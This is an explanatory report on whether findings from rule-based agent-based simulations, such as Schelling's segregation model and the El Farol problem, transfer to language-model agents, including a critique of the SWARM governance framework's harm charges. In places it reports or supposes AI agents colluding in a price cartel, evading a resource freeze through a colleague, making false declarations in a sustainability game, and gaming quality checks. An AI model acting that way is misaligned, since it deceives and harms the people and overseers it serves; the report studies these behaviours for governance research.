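# Do results from rule-based simulated agents transfer to language model agents?

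## What would it mean for a simulation result to transfer?

An agent-based model is a simulation in which many agents act and interact while a researcher observes the outcome for the group. The agents may stand for households, traders, voters or computer programs. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the method in social science back to the early 1970s. Researchers use it where a real experiment would be impossible or unethical, for example to see how a tax or penalty affects a population that can react to it. For most of the method's history, agents followed rules that researchers wrote in advance. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulations in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT, makes the agents' decisions. It is an open question how much of what researchers learned from the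 older simulations holds for the newer ones.

### Schelling's model of segregation

The economist Thomas Schelling ran the best-known agent-based model, which is also one of the oldest, by hand. He wanted to know how much residential segregation could come from individual choices alone, without organised discrimination or differences in income. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971), he placed 138 counters of two colours at random on a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, which left about a third of the squares empty. A counter's neighbours are the counters on the eight squares around it. If fewer than half of them share its colour, the counter moves to the nearest vacant square where at least half would. Schelling moved these counters one at a time, then moved any that the earlier moves had left with too few neighbours of their own colour, and continued until the rule required no more moves.

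At the start, the average counter of one colour had 53 per cent like-coloured neighbours and the average counter of the other had 46 per cent, so the typical counter already had roughly what its rule required. At the end, the shares were about five-sixths and four-fifths, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. No counter needs that much separation to satisfy its rule. Each move changes the neighbourhoods of the counters around the old and new positions, and some of those counters then move too. When Schelling lowered the requirement to about a third, only slight segregation followed.

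*Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) points out that Schelling's model shows preferences alone could segregate a city, not that they do so in real cities. Schelling's own results also call for caution. In another version of the model, each counter looked for three of its own colour among the eight surrounding squares and treated the other colour exactly like empty space. The board ended up about as segregated as before, with just over 75 per cent like-coloured neighbours, so someone who saw only the final boards could not have told which rule had produced which.

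Small changes to the rule can also change the result. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2026) simulated 54 versions of the moving rule. Only 14 showed the plain switch from mixing to segregation that made the model famous. Another 20 showed that switch but then a second one back out of segregation at high thresholds, where satisfactory squares become too rare to find. Ten never segregated, and which of these patterns the last ten showed depended on how far the agents searched. So a finding can fail to transfer even between two slightly different rule-based scripts.

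### Scripted, learning and LLM agents

An agent's decision rule is whatever turns its observations into an action. The environment is everything else in the simulation, including the board or network, the order of moves, the payoffs and how actions combine. The cleanest way to compare two kinds of agent is to keep the environment the same and change only the decision rule.

A rule-based, or scripted, agent makes every decision by following a rule the researcher wrote. *Too human to model* (Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell, 2026) gives the example of a one-line rule from a standard model of how new products spread. In each step, usually a year, the agent draws two random numbers between 0 and 1. It adopts the product if the first is below p, which represents the pull of advertising, or if the second is below q times the share of its neighbours who have already adopted.

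A learning agent adjusts its choices based on the rewards it receives. The usual example is a Q-learner, which keeps a table of estimated values for each action in each situation, mostly picks the action with the highest value, and updates that action's estimate after receiving the reward. The researcher writes the learning procedure, but the resulting behaviour depends on what happens during training, so learning agents fall somewhere between scripted agents and LLM agents.

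With an LLM agent, the program describes the agent's situation in a prompt, which is the text the language model receives, and converts the model's reply into an action. A memory is a store of earlier events, and the program copies passages from it into later prompts. A persona is a description of the character the model should play.

Zeng and colleagues consider replacing the one-line rule with LLM agents. They imagine a technology enthusiast called Novy and a cautious traditionalist called Stony, who talk about the new product once a year and then decide whether to adopt it. The conversation may well be more lifelike than a pair of random numbers, but this version has no p or q. If Stony holds out for six years, a researcher can't point to a parameter as the cause.

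### Why researchers still script their agents

The most obvious reason to use rule-based agents instead of LLMs is speed. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) took a standard program for Schelling's model, on a board of 20 by 20 squares, and had an LLM decide which neighbours counted as similar for one agent. Twenty runs took about 2 seconds with the original program and 8,917 seconds, or nearly two and a half hours, with the single LLM agent. The share of contented agents followed the same course in both versions, although one agent among roughly 320 could hardly have changed it. A study of governance may need thousands of runs to compare several policies at several settings, which soon becomes impractical if LLMs make every decision.

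Scripted simulations are also easier to repeat. Given the same starting number for its random draws, a scripted model should produce the same run every time. When the AI company Thinking Machines sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times with the randomness setting at zero, it got 80 different answers. The company's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the variation to server load, which changes how the software groups requests and so the order in which it adds numbers. Modified software made all 1,000 answers identical, so exact repetition is possible, at least for researchers who run the model themselves. In a separate speed test, however, the modified software took 42 seconds for work that normally took 26.

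The causes of a result are also harder to identify with LLM agents than with scripted ones. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), both kinds of agent played the same game of production and attack. All scripted agents in a run shared the same preferences, so the researchers could attribute a difference between two runs to a difference between two known rules. Nobody can yet do that for a language model with billions of parameters.

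Larooij and Törnberg recall that rule-based modelling went through its own replication crisis. Other researchers could almost never reproduce published models, and some findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Modellers also often chose rules simply because they seemed sensible, so the causes that a script makes visible may not be the right ones.

These trade-offs now matter in practice because LLM agents do business with each other. In *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026), the payments trade publication PYMNTS describes agents that already negotiate supplier contracts. Its *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) raises the possibility that a purchasing agent told to find the lowest price might, in following that instruction, form a cartel with rival buyers' agents to cap what any of them will pay. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev,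 Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that the properties of individual agents do not necessarily predict such collective harms. They propose governing groups of agents through market rules, audits and reputation systems.

Scripted simulations take less compute than LLM runs, so a designer could test a hundred versions of such a measure on scripted agents and then try only the best five on LLM agents. This helps only if those five include the versions that work on LLM agents.

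### Five things that can transfer

A result transfers from one kind of agent to another if it is true of both. But "result" can mean at least five things here, and a study may support one while refuting another.

Suppose 100 boats share a fishery and each has a quota. The group outcome is the number of boats that exceed their quota. The authority has two governance levers, or settings it can change to improve this outcome: it can audit catches or fine offenders. A researcher simulates the fishery with scripted boats and then with LLM boats, and gets these (invented) figures.

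| Lever | Scripted boats over quota | LLM boats over quota |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 30 |
| Audits | 40 | 25 |
| Fines | 20 | 10 |

The outcome does not transfer, since the scripted model gives 60 offenders without any lever and the LLM version gives 30. The effect of a lever transfers in direction but not in size, as fines make 40 scripted boats comply but only 20 LLM boats. The ranking of levers does transfer, because fines beat audits and audits beat doing nothing in both models. An official could safely have relied on the scripted model to choose between audits and fines, but not to forecast next year's catch.

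The table cannot show whether the mechanism transfers, because different mechanisms can produce matching outcomes, as Schelling's two rules did with their near-identical boards. The scripted boats might compare the likely fine with the value of the extra fish. The LLM boats might stay within the quota because the word "fine" marks overfishing as wrong, whatever the amount. Two tests could help distinguish these mechanisms: doubling the fine, or calling it a "fee" while keeping the payoffs the same. The second test changes only the framing, which is the wording and story used to present a decision to the agent. If the LLM boats ignore the amount and react to the word, the ranking in the table may no longer hold once someone rewords the regulations.

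Finally, a measuring method may transfer. A researcher can use the same count of boats over quota, the same segregation index, or the same procedure for estimating a lever's effect with any kind of agent. This is useful, but it is the weakest of the five claims, because computing an index on a society of LLM agents does not yet show whether any earlier finding holds there.

### Direct and behavioural effects

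Some levers work only if agents react to them, and others work regardless. A little notation separates the two. Write the outcome as Y(g, b), where g is the lever (0 for off, 1 for on) and b is the agents' behaviour. Let b0 be how they behave with the lever off and b1 how they behave with it on. The total effect of the lever is then the sum of two parts:

Y(1, b1) − Y(0, b0) = [Y(1, b0) − Y(0, b0)] + [Y(1, b1) − Y(1, b0)]

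The first bracket is the direct effect, the part that would occur even if no agent changed its behaviour. The second is the behavioural effect, the part that occurs because agents change what they do. Behaviour here means the actions agents attempt, not their decision rules. If a scripted agent's formula includes the size of a fine, introducing the fine changes the agent's actions but not its formula, and that change in actions counts in the second bracket.

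Y(1, b0) describes a situation in which the lever is on but everyone acts as if it were off. A real government can rarely observe this, but a researcher can often create it easily in a simulation by recording the actions from a run with the lever off and replaying them with the lever on.

Suppose ten agents draw on a shared pool. Nine take 5 units a round and one takes 15, so the group takes 60. A freeze then shuts out the heavy user, whatever that agent thinks about it. If the others carry on as before, the group takes 45, and the direct effect is −15. If the other nine notice that more is left and raise their take to 6 units each, the total is 54, the behavioural effect is +9, and the freeze saves only 6 units overall. If the freeze instead frightens them into taking 4 units each, the total is 36 and the behavioural effect is −9, while the direct effect is still −15.

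Replace the freeze with a fine on any agent that takes more than 10 units. If nobody reacts, the group still takes 60 and the direct effect on the pool is zero. If the heavy user cuts back to 10, the group takes 55, and the whole saving of 5 is behavioural. A fine deters only an agent that responds to fines. (The split depends on the chosen outcome. Had the researcher measured the agents' bank balances, the fine would have had a direct effect as well.)

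This suggests that direct effects should transfer from scripted agents to LLM agents more readily than behavioural effects. Direct effects come from the environment, whose code can stay the same when the researcher replaces the agents, while behavioural effects depend on the agents themselves. This hypothesis seems plausible but needs testing, and it could fail in at least two ways.

The direct effect itself depends on b0. If ten LLM agents each take 6 units to begin with, freezing any one of them saves 6 units instead of 15. The scripted model's logic would still hold, but its estimate of the saving would be wrong. The direct effect may also transfer perfectly and hardly matter. A frozen LLM agent that can still send messages might ask a colleague to draw the 15 units on its behalf, which a script without a rule for asking favours could not have predicted. The direct effect would still be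 −15, but the behavioural effect would be +15, so the freeze would save nothing.

### Predicting LLM agents and imitating people

Researchers run LLM simulations with two aims, which they do not always distinguish. Some use LLM agents as stand-ins for people and judge the results against human behaviour. Others want to know what LLM agents themselves will do, because such agents are going to trade, negotiate or share resources. Whether results from rule-based agents transfer to LLM agents is a question about the behaviour of LLM agents themselves, yet much of the available evidence comes from studies that use them as stand-ins for people.

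In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, a good example of the imitation aim, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large experiment in which people on a network chose each round whether to cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them. Nine language models in the same environment produced very different levels of cooperation. The researchers continued with the model closest to the human average, so its agreement with that average is less impressive than if they had picked the model in advance. Like the human players, this model's agents cooperated less after the first rounds and then settled down, but they varied far less from one another than people did. On a regular grid, people cooperated in 37 per cent of rounds on average, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, while the LLM agents averaged 29 per cent, with a standard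 deviation of 7 points. The agents also responded differently to what their neighbours had just done, so the model roughly reproduced the group outcome but not the mechanism behind it.

*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes this lack of variety as a tendency to act as an "average persona". Fewer than half of the 21 studies it reviewed explicitly checked whether agents varied as much as people do. The lack of variety is a serious defect for anyone who wants to imitate a human population, but not for anyone who wants to predict LLM agents. It may even help with prediction, because a scripted model with identical agents could suit a uniform population of LLM agents better than it suits people.

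Warnings about using LLMs in place of human subjects need the same care. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that an LLM can match the direction of a human effect without being a valid surrogate, and that estimating the effect's size still requires human data. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls for checks in each domain before anyone trusts LLMs to rank experimental scenarios. Both papers distinguish between direction, size and ranking much as the fishery example does, but they compare LLMs with people, so they cannot settle whether a script predicts an LLM agent.

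There is less work on the prediction aim. Itkin (2026), in *Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies*, fitted small statistical models to 9,455 recorded runs in which groups of 32 LLM agents influenced each other's opinions. Itkin takes the recorded LLM behaviour as the reference and says that reproducing it does not show that the simulations describe human societies. Adding the opinions of an agent's neighbours to the statistical model improved its prediction of that agent's next opinion in all 16 settings, but improved the forecast for the group reliably in only some conditions. When a model has to generate every later opinion itself, its small errors become inputs to its next predictions, and they can add up or cancel out. A simple rule may therefore fit each LLM agent quite well and still get the group wrong, so a test of transfer has to compare whole simulated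 groups as well as single decisions.

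## Do classic simulation results survive when a language model replaces the rules?

One way to compare whole groups is to take a famous rule-based model, let an LLM make the agents' decisions, and check whether the original result comes back. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this with ten models in *SOCIOVERSE2*, using a benchmark from a companion study, *Employing Large Language Models in Agent-Based Social Science Simulations*, which the group posted in 2025 as code and results. They conclude that an LLM can serve as a "drop-in replacement" for the rules. Several smaller studies suggest that this depends a good deal on how much of the rule the prompt already contains.

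### The ten-model benchmark

The ten models include Schelling's segregation model, a traffic jam, an evacuating crowd, a flock of birds, a spreading rumour and a rebellion. Another is Sugarscape, in which agents gather food from a grid and some become much richer than others. The populations range from 40 birds to 810 residents. In each model, the scripted agent and the LLM agent differ only in their decision rule. Both receive the same observations and choose from the same kinds of action, such as "move" or "stay" for a resident and a new heading for a bird.

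To measure agreement, Zhang and colleagues ran each scripted model ten times and averaged a few of its outcomes, such as the mean speed of the cars and the share that had stopped. They then scored every run by its distance from those averages. If a model has K outcomes, x_k is outcome k in the run and r_k is the scripted average for it, the consistency score is

1 − √[ (1/K) Σ ((x_k − r_k) / r_k)² ]

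A run that matches every average scores 1, and a run that is 10 per cent off on every outcome scores 0.9.

The scripted models scored only 0.911 on average for agreement with themselves, because chance makes their runs differ. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.900, GPT-4o 0.898 and Qwen3-235B 0.885, with three runs per model for each LLM. All three LLMs date from 2024 or the first half of 2025 and are well behind current ones. Newer LLMs would probably make fewer arithmetic mistakes, but we can't infer much from that about how they would behave when a prompt leaves the decision open.

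Some clear failures don't show up in the averages. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players gains by exploiting the other, although both do better if both cooperate. The benchmark uses a tournament in which fixed strategies play each other repeatedly, so the scripted version comes out almost the same every time. All three LLMs scored well below the scripted version. In such a tournament, a single mistake can lower both players' scores for the rest of a game. For example, two players might both follow "tit for tat", which means cooperating first and then copying the opponent's last move. With the usual payoffs, each earns 3 points a round for as long as they cooperate. If one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, and they take turns exploiting each other until the game ends, averaging 2.5 points each per round.

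The LLMs also had trouble with flocking. Each bird must calculate a heading from its neighbours' positions and headings, and small errors directly affect outcomes such as how well the flock is aligned. Yet the LLMs behaved much like the scripted agents in the evacuation model, where actions are also continuous. Zhang and colleagues recommend mixing scripted and LLM agents for tasks that need exact calculation.

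### What the score leaves out

Some outcomes in the score were nearly guaranteed. For Schelling's model, the score uses the number of satisfied residents at the start and at the end. The random starting positions determine the first number before any agent makes a decision. The second will be close to the whole population whenever dissatisfied residents keep moving until they are satisfied, whatever their reasons. Neither number measures segregation. Because the first number is almost automatically right, a run that ended with 20 per cent too few satisfied residents would still score 0.86.

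The rumour model has a similar problem, since one of its two outcomes is the size of the largest connected part of the network. In the minority game, 301 agents choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. One of its three outcomes is average attendance on one side, which agents choosing at random would also match. The other two are the standard deviation of attendance and its square.

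The score is also higher when runs vary less around the scripted average. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the scripted runs on the minority game because their runs were closer to the scripted average than individual scripted runs were. An LLM population that produced exactly the average outcome every time would score a perfect 1, even though the scripted model never behaves that way.

For governance, the larger gap is that the benchmark mostly compares outcomes at fixed settings. The government's legitimacy is an obvious lever in the rebellion model, but the benchmark fixes it at 0.82. The opinion model is a partial exception. Its score counts the clusters of opinion that form at three values of the "confidence bound", the largest difference in opinion at which one agent still takes another's into account. But this bound is part of the agents' rule, so changing it tests whether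 an LLM follows a changed rule more than whether it responds to a policy. Every kind of agent, including scripted ones, also scored lowest on this task. The benchmark is decent evidence that some outcomes transfer, but it provides little evidence about the effects of levers or their ranking.

### Carrying out the rule or making the decision

Another problem with the "drop-in replacement" reading is that an LLM given the percentage of like-coloured neighbours and a choice between "move" and "stay" has little left to decide. If the prompt also states the threshold, the LLM only has to compare two numbers. Success then shows that the LLM can follow a script, but is much weaker evidence of what it would do without one.

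Zhang and colleagues did try less rigid instructions in one further test of Schelling's model, on a 20-by-20 board with a threshold of three-eighths. When the LLM residents received the rule's numbers, all of them were satisfied by step 12, following the same course as the scripted residents. In another version, the prompt described the neighbourhood in words and gave each resident a persona that included moving costs, patience and confidence in the status quo. These residents moved less readily, and the board reached the same fully segregated state at step 18.

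The final outcome transferred, but the timing did not. That could matter to a city that wants to act before the pattern sets, since it would have 50% more time. The unchanged outcome is also not very surprising, because moving costs, patience and confidence in the status quo give agents reasons to delay a move but no reason to prefer a mixed neighbourhood.

A study of simulated ants gives a better idea of how much a prompt may need to contain. In *Multi-Agent Systems Powered by Large Language Models*, Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2025) used GPT-4o in place of the scripts in two standard models from NetLogo, a widely used program for agent-based modelling. In the first model, ants look for food, carry it back to the nest and leave a scent trail for others to follow. The first prompt described this task in general terms and listed the possible actions. With this prompt, the ants sometimes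 walked away from the stronger scent or released scent unexpectedly, and the colony never organised its foraging.

Eight revisions followed. One told ants without food to follow the strongest trail, and another told ants to use the nest scent only when carrying food. In the fifth version, the program reported which direction had the stronger scent instead of giving scent strengths as numbers, so the LLM no longer had to compare them. In the ninth, the LLM could answer "random" and NetLogo would pick the direction.

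Colonies of ten ants collected about 85 units of food in 1,000 steps, whether a script or an LLM made the ants' decisions. The LLM colonies varied less, with a standard deviation of about 7 units over five runs, against about 20 for the scripted ones. But the researchers had kept revising the prompt until the LLM ants behaved like the scripted ants, and the final prompt was more or less the script in English.

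The second model simulated a flock of birds, and its prompt needed five versions. The prompt had to specify compass headings, ask for reasoning before the answer and require the shortest turn. In one sample reply from Jimenez-Romero and colleagues, the LLM gives the right heading despite a mistake in its reasoning. A neighbour lies almost due south of the bird, at about 172 degrees, but the LLM puts it at 248 degrees, which is the direction the neighbour is facing. The mistake happens not to change the result, because both directions are clockwise from the bird's own heading and the rules limit this turn to 3 degrees. Someone who recorded only the birds' actions would have counted this as perfect agreement.

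Only five of the 30 birds used the LLM. They kept to the edges of the flock and collided less often than the scripted birds. The scripted birds had 9.2 flocking neighbours on average, compared with 11.4 in a fully scripted flock. Evidently, a minority of LLM agents can alter the results for scripted agents even when the scripted agents' rule is unchanged.

The single LLM agent that Blando and colleagues put into Schelling's model had even less to decide. Its prompt gave it a preference for blue or red, and it judged each neighbour by a message, either "Sky is beautiful" or "Fire is beautiful". The ordinary program did the rest. Of the four LLMs they tried beforehand, the two smallest still misclassified messages or got stuck, while the two larger ones passed every check. Blando and colleagues warn against treating LLMs as transparent replacements for rules, which is nearly the opposite of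 the lesson Zhang and colleagues draw.

### The El Farol problem and Sugarscape

The results are different when the prompt describes a situation and leaves the choice to the LLM. The El Farol problem, which the economist Brian Arthur introduced in 1994, is a good test because it has no obviously correct action. Each Thursday, a group of people decide separately whether to go to a bar that is pleasant only if fewer than a certain share of them, typically 60 per cent, turn up. In the scripted solution that *Econophysics* (2009) describes, every agent has several ways of predicting attendance from past weeks, uses the one that has worked best so far, and goes if the prediction is below the limit. Attendance then swings irregularly around the limit.

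Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 GPT-4o agents on a grid with a bar in the middle. The prompt gave them no task. Agents could walk around and message others nearby, and those inside the bar learned whether it was comfortable or too crowded. The bar became too crowded once 12 agents were inside. In ten runs, attendance rose to that limit and tended to settle slightly above it.

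Average attendance was similar to Arthur's result, but attendance in his model swings around the limit, so the bar is pleasant on many nights. Here it settled just above the limit, so the bar was nearly always too crowded. The mechanism was different too. The language model agents did not know how many others were in the bar, so they had little basis for a forecast. They gathered in groups before going in, invited each other along, and sent cheerful messages about keeping up the positive energy despite the crowd. Crowding did have some effect, as the share of decisions to stay put inside the bar fell from 76.5 to 42.4 per cent when it was too full. When Takata and colleagues replaced the bar with a library, which would not change the results of Arthur's script, the agents did not show the same tendency to gather first.

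Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, stayed closer to the original game. Groups of three or four LLM agents chose in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. They knew the group size, capacity and recent attendance. An agent gained a point for requesting when there was room or for staying away when there was not, and lost a point otherwise. Mori and Johnson compared the LLM agents with agents that requested at random, each with a probability equal to the capacity divided by the group size.

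Four agents choosing at random overload a system with room for two in 31.25 per cent of rounds, because three or four of them make a request in 5 of the 16 equally likely combinations. Groups of smaller LLMs overloaded it in 53.8 per cent of rounds and groups of larger ones in 72.5 per cent. The difference between smaller and larger LLMs may not be due to size, because personalities and the method of adding randomness also varied between runs. Mori and Johnson also put 19 of the 20 large-model agents from their four-agent experiments in a cluster that, on average, contributed little to overload, which is hard to reconcile with the 72.5 per cent overload rate.

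Personality prompts had a clearer effect. With three agents and room for one, random agents would overload the system in 25.9 per cent of rounds. Agents whose prompt called them cautious did so in 25 per cent, those told that patterns repeat in 81 per cent, and optimists in 89 per cent. The optimists' figures fit a simple explanation, that each agent made requests too often. Their choices were almost uncorrelated, and three agents that each independently make a request 80 per cent of the time will overload the system in about 90 per cent of rounds. Mori and Johnson suggest instead that LLM agents overload the system because they reason alike and so act in step. The optimists kept making requests although the feedback showed that they were losing, whereas Arthur's agents would have dropped a prediction that failed so regularly.

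Neither experiment ran Arthur's scripted agents in the same environment as the LLM agents, so neither isolates the effect of the decision rule. But they show that LLM agents can miss the classic result by a wide margin. The minority game is a formal version of the El Farol problem, and two LLMs outscored the script on it in the ten-model benchmark. Whether the result seems to transfer can depend on the prompt and on which outcome researchers measure.

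There is less evidence for Sugarscape. The benchmark version has 200 agents and measures their average wealth, survival rate and inequality. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) describes a freer variant with eight LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still, reproducing takes 150, and an agent with no energy left dies. The prompt describes the environment and the possible actions but doesn't include an instruction to survive. This is a reasonable way to find out what LLM agents do without a script, but the agents can also send each other messages in ordinary language, and the energy rules are specific to this experiment. Any difference from the original Sugarscape could therefore come from the environment as well as from the LLM.

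### Matching a curve and predicting a lever

Most of these studies replace the rules with a language model but don't vary the simulation's other features. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* is more useful here because it switches several features of its sustainability game on and off. Twenty agents, each with about five neighbours on a network, play for up to 40 steps. They own polluting industry, clean industry and military force, and an agent with more force than a neighbour can attack that neighbour and take some of its industry. Polluting industry uses up a shared biosphere, as does any military force that clean industry does not offset. The biosphere never grows back, although the LLM agents' prompt implies that it can. If it runs out, everyone loses.

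The LLM agents all used gpt-5-mini, a small model from 2025. The scripted agents had fixed preferences about what to produce, and three traits that determined which neighbour they targeted, how much force they risked and how often they attacked. The researchers drew these preferences at random for each run.

One feature let each LLM agent declare whom it would attack next turn, or that it would attack nobody. With declarations, the share of runs in which the biosphere ran out fell from 40 to 7 per cent, and the average share of the biosphere left at the end rose from 26 to 42 per cent. This happened even though 44 per cent of declarations were false when the prompt gave no permission to lie, and 65 per cent were false when it did.

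The 7 per cent figure combines runs in which agents could see how truthful their neighbours had been with runs in which they could not. The biosphere never ran out in the first group but did in 13 per cent of the second, so 13 per cent is the better estimate for declarations alone. With declarations, attacks rose slightly, from 303 to 334 per run, and the average share of agents alive at the end fell from 65 to 35 per cent. Declarations would therefore suit a regulator trying to protect the biosphere, but perhaps not one trying to keep individual agents alive.

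For each set of LLM runs, the researchers picked out the 1 per cent of scripted runs that most closely matched its resource levels over time and its rate of attacks. These scripted runs reproduced the broad trends in the LLM runs. They also clustered around particular values of the three attack traits, which suggests that the LLM groups behaved a little like scripted groups with those values. But the scripted runs did not capture how the LLM agents' behaviour changed when the researchers switched on declarations or other features.

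A declaration uses up no resources, so it has no direct effect on the biosphere. It also cannot change the behaviour of scripted agents that neither make nor read declarations. In a scripted simulation, declarations would therefore do nothing, but among LLM agents they came with a large fall in extinction. Telling scripted agents how much of the biosphere is left would not change their behaviour either, because they have no input for the size of the stock. But LLM agents that started with a large stock preserved 57 per cent of it when they had this information and 73 per cent when they did not.

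Scripted agents can closely fit LLM runs without predicting the lever's effect. Suppose that scripted agents with an aggressiveness of 0.3 closely match the LLM runs without declarations, and scripted agents with an aggressiveness of 0.5 closely match the runs with them (both numbers are invented). A researcher who had seen only the first set of runs could not have known that declarations would move the best-fitting value from 0.3 to 0.5. Finding out required running the LLM agents with declarations, which the script was supposed to make unnecessary.

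Picking the best 1 per cent makes a good fit even less surprising, because a large pool of random scripts will often contain a few that come close to any given curve. Those few may work quite differently from the LLM agents, just as Schelling's two different rules produced similar boards. A harder test would be to fit a script to LLM runs without declarations, add a rule for how agents respond to a declaration, and then predict the runs with declarations before seeing them.

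## What did one governance framework find when it was run on both kinds of agent?

The most direct test of transfer would vary the same governance mechanism for scripted agents and for LLM agents and compare the results. SWARM (System-Wide Assessment of Risk in Multi-agent systems) is free software that allows this, because it includes taxes, audits and other mechanisms and supports both kinds of agent. In *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems*, Aiersilan and Savitt (2026) tested the mechanisms on scripted agents and, in separate tests, ran the framework on several LLMs. They concluded that governance mechanisms designed for scripted agents "transfer without modification" to LLM agents, but separate tests don't support that conclusion.

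### How SWARM scores an interaction

In each step of a SWARM simulation, one agent proposes an interaction to another, and the proposal may be accepted or rejected. Honest agents mostly succeed at their tasks. Opportunistic agents make less effort and get more variable results. Deceptive agents make their work look good without achieving much, and adversarial agents try to do the most harm. Some scenarios add cautious agents, which deal only with partners that have a clean record, or "threshold dancers", which aim to stay just inside the limits the rules set.

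All of these are scripts. The program draws an honest agent's task progress at random from a bell curve centred on 0.8, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an opportunist's from a wider curve centred on 0.4.

SWARM then estimates the probability p that an interaction was beneficial. It starts by combining four signals into a score v:

v = 0.4 × task progress + 0.2 × rework + 0.2 × checks + 0.2 × engagement

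The rework signal is 1 if nobody had to redo anything and falls towards −1 as repetitions mount up. The checks signal does the same for rejections by a verifier and for misuse of tools. Engagement measures whether the partner became more or less involved. A standard curve turns the score into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

An honest agent with task progress of 0.8, a clean record and neutral engagement has a v of 0.72 and a p of 0.81.

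The payoffs depend on p. A beneficial interaction creates a surplus of s⁺ and a harmful one a loss of s⁻, so the expected surplus is p·s⁺ − (1−p)·s⁻, which the two agents share. A harmful interaction also does damage of h to others, so the expected harm is (1−p)·h. In the baseline scenario, s⁺ is 2, s⁻ is 1 and h is 2, so an interaction with a p of 0.7 has an expected surplus of 1.1 and an expected harm of 0.6. Toxicity, the main safety measure, is the average of 1−p over all accepted interactions. Welfare is the agents' total payoff.

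Measures based on the probability p can detect a gradual decline that pass-or-fail checks miss. They did so in one simulation, where an agent cut its costs by 98 per cent over 579 interactions and let its quality slip while still passing every check.

But a deceptive agent can still get a high p if its signals look good. For example, an agent with task progress of 0 but a clean record and full marks for engagement has a v of 0.6 and a p of 0.77, which is higher than the average of 0.742 that Aiersilan and Savitt report for honest agents. They acknowledge that nobody has calibrated p against human judgements of which interactions were beneficial. The average they report for adversarial agents, 0.098, is lower than the formula allows, since p cannot fall below 0.119 when v is at least −1. The averages may come from a slightly different version of the score.

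### Charging agents for the harm they do

One of SWARM's levers charges agents for harm to others. Each of the two agents in an interaction pays a share ρ (rho) of the expected harm. At ρ = 0 they pay nothing, and at ρ = 1 each pays the full amount. Economists have long recommended charges like this for pollution, on the theory that factories will pollute less if they have to pay for it.

Aiersilan and Savitt ran the simulation five times at each of six values of ρ. The last column of the table below, added for this report, shows the straight line 262.14 − 329.65ρ, which joins the first and last welfare figures.

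| ρ | Toxicity | Welfare | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.3150 | 262.14 | 262.14 |
| 0.1 | 0.3150 | 229.18 | 229.18 |
| 0.3 | 0.3150 | 163.24 | 163.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.3150 | 97.32 | 97.32 |
| 0.7 | 0.3150 | 31.38 | 31.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.3150 | −67.51 | −67.51 |

Toxicity is the same to four decimal places in every row, and welfare stays within about 0.01 of the line. Real responses to a price are rarely this regular. These results are regular because no agent's script uses ρ. The agents propose and accept the same interactions whatever the charge, so p and toxicity stay the same. The program multiplies the same total harm by a larger ρ each time and subtracts the product from the payoffs.

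The scripts fix the agents' behaviour, so in the notation Y(g, b) every row has the same b. The behavioural effect is therefore zero, and the fall in welfare is entirely a direct effect. Aiersilan and Savitt say much the same, explaining that ρ enters the payoffs as a cost without changing the quality of interactions, and they list unresponsive agents among the limits of their work. The experiment cannot show that harm charges fail to make agents safer, because a charge could do so only by changing their behaviour, which the scripts prevent.

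The collapse in welfare also comes partly from how welfare is calculated. Because both agents pay, the harm is charged twice at ρ = 1. The two payments total 329.65, so the harm itself is about 165. The same harm occurs at ρ = 0, but the welfare figure of 262 leaves it out. Subtracting the harm once gives 97, the same figure as in the row for ρ = 0.5. If welfare included the harm to others and treated the charge as a payment to them, it would be 97 in every row.

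This problem has come up elsewhere in the project. SWARM's findings page describes a "purity paradox", in which populations with only 20 per cent honest agents had 55 per cent higher welfare than fully honest ones. The page attributes the paradox to how the simulation accounts for harm, and reports that it disappears once ρ reaches 0.5.

### What happens when agents can refuse

At ρ = 1, the agents would have been better off doing nothing, which would have given them roughly zero instead of −67.51. An agent that cared about its payoff would start turning interactions down, and it is easy to work out which ones. With the baseline payoffs and an equal split of the surplus, and leaving out taxes and reputation, an agent receives

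½ × [2p − (1−p)] − 2ρ(1−p)

This is positive only if p is greater than (0.5 + 2ρ) / (1.5 + 2ρ). Without a charge, the agent gains from any interaction with p above 0.33. At ρ = 1, it gains only if p is above 0.71. If every agent then refused the interactions on which it expected to lose, no accepted interaction would have a toxicity above 0.29, so the average would be below the 0.315 in the table.

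Aiersilan and Savitt tested something close to this in a companion simulation built with Mesa, a Python library for agent-based models. They used an adaptive standard for accepting interactions instead of a fixed one. At ρ = 1, toxicity fell by 34 per cent and welfare rose by 137 per cent. They don't report the welfare totals behind that percentage, so it can't be applied to the −67.51 above. They also attribute the recovery in welfare to learning agents that improve their work after a rejection, which makes it hard to tell how much of it came from the adaptive standard alone.

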